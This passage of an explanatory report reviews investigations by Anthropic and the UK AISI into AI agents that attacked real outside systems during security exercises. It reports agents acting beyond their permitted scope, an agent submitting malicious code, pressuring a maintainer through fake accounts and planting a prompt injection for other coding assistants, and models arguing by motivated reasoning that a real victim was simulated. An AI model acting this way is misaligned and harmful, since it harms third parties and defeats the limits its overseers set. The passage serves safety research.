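| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| User message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission had a large effect on the model's behavior, which supports Anthropic's view that the attack depended on the model assuming it was authorized. The model's reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Evidence that the company was real had little effect because the model already accepted that it was.

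Both effective cues were close to commands, however, and a model might obey a prohibition even if it had no prior belief about authorization. A neutral cue, such as a document showing that the company had no connection with the organizers, would be a better test. Follow-up questions provide a little more evidence. When asked whether it had authorization, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission. The model could therefore recognize that it lacked permission, but it had seldom considered the question without being asked.

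The later replays also suggest that the internal model's decision to stop, which in July was the most reassuring part of the three incidents, was unusual. The model backed away only 5.5% of the time in the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it were set on continuing in some runs, it might never stop in those runs. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

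Both the evidence and the lack of a permitted way to give up influenced this model. Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to zero. The attack began after the evaluation system automatically shut down the model's assigned target. When researchers changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. An operator could prevent some of these attacks by giving the model a permitted way to stop, without first determining what it believed.

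### How much is specific to Mythos 5?

Changing the evidence shows what a model responds to, but not whether its disposition is unusual, so Anthropic also gave the same transcripts to other models. At action 67, Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in about 23% of runs, the lowest rate of the nine models tested. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined every time. Because the prompt, tool outputs and recorded actions were the same for all nine, the difference in rates came from the models themselves.

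A model that inherits another's transcript may change course more easily than one continuing its own work, so these figures could make the other models look better than they are. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and had each model work on them from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

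In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. These simulations therefore can't show whether a model would also act harmfully if it wrongly concluded that something was fake. Mythos 5 was more willing than its successors to cause apparent harm in the simulations.

Anthropic also compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that shared the first part of its reinforcement learning but then received more training on where to stop. This training included tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. On a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, this version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Since both versions faced the same scenarios, this is unusually direct evidence that training can change the disposition. However, the comparison only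 covers reasoning in simulations, and the original cause of Mythos 5's behaviour remains unknown.

No experiment in the September assessment reran the original exercise from the beginning with only the prompt's false statement corrected. That comparison would most directly measure how much the operational error contributed. The replays start partway through, so some of the harm in them may continue what the model had already been doing. In replays that lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs, which may have been less convincing than real ones from the internet.

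Language models also graded most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check every judgement. They are more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates. At action 67, for instance, Mythos 5 proceeded on the next turn about 77% of the time by one measure, and by another, it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of five-turn runs, so neither figure should be read as the model's overall rate of attack.

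### A second incident in the United Kingdom

The configuration error can't explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access for a security exercise. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The model also planted a prompt injection for other AI coding assistants, so the agent was the attacker in this case.

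Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, investigated the incident for AISI. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and used software to condense it into the kind of summary agents use to continue long tasks. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 simulated turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

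With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Even when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs. These counts include both preparing an attack and attempting one.

As in Anthropic's result at action 67, information changed what the model wrote but not what it did. The two are even more clearly separate here, because the answers and the actions came from different continuations of the same summary. A model that answers correctly when asked may never reason about the question while working. Across the models tested, explicit reasoning about real harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model continued attacking.

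Anthropic's single line about the public internet stopped the original attack, but 16 additions to AISI's summary did not. This may be because Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI's information was in a summary that moved further back in the context as the model took more turns. That would fit the fading scope reminder, but nobody has tested this explanation across the two incidents. As Mythos 5 continued AISI's task, it also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, similar to how it acknowledged harm less over the course of Anthropic's incident.

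Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. It occasionally cited a message it had posted itself. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

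Järviniemi and colleagues see this one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was human, so arguing for the truth required fewer bad arguments. Their better argument is that Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

Like Mythos 5, other models showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the researchers found clear gaps in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

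To see how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six exceeded 8%. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. These reasons matter because a low attack rate is less reassuring if the model only lacked an opportunity.

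The models' suspicions that they were being tested make them harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models did so more often, and this suspicion may have made them behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

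METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four known incidents, including an earlier one with a version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic has promised METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period, and AISI is sharing its transcripts too. By early December 2026, METR had published no findings on either Mythos 5 incident, though its staff had examined other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concerned OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.
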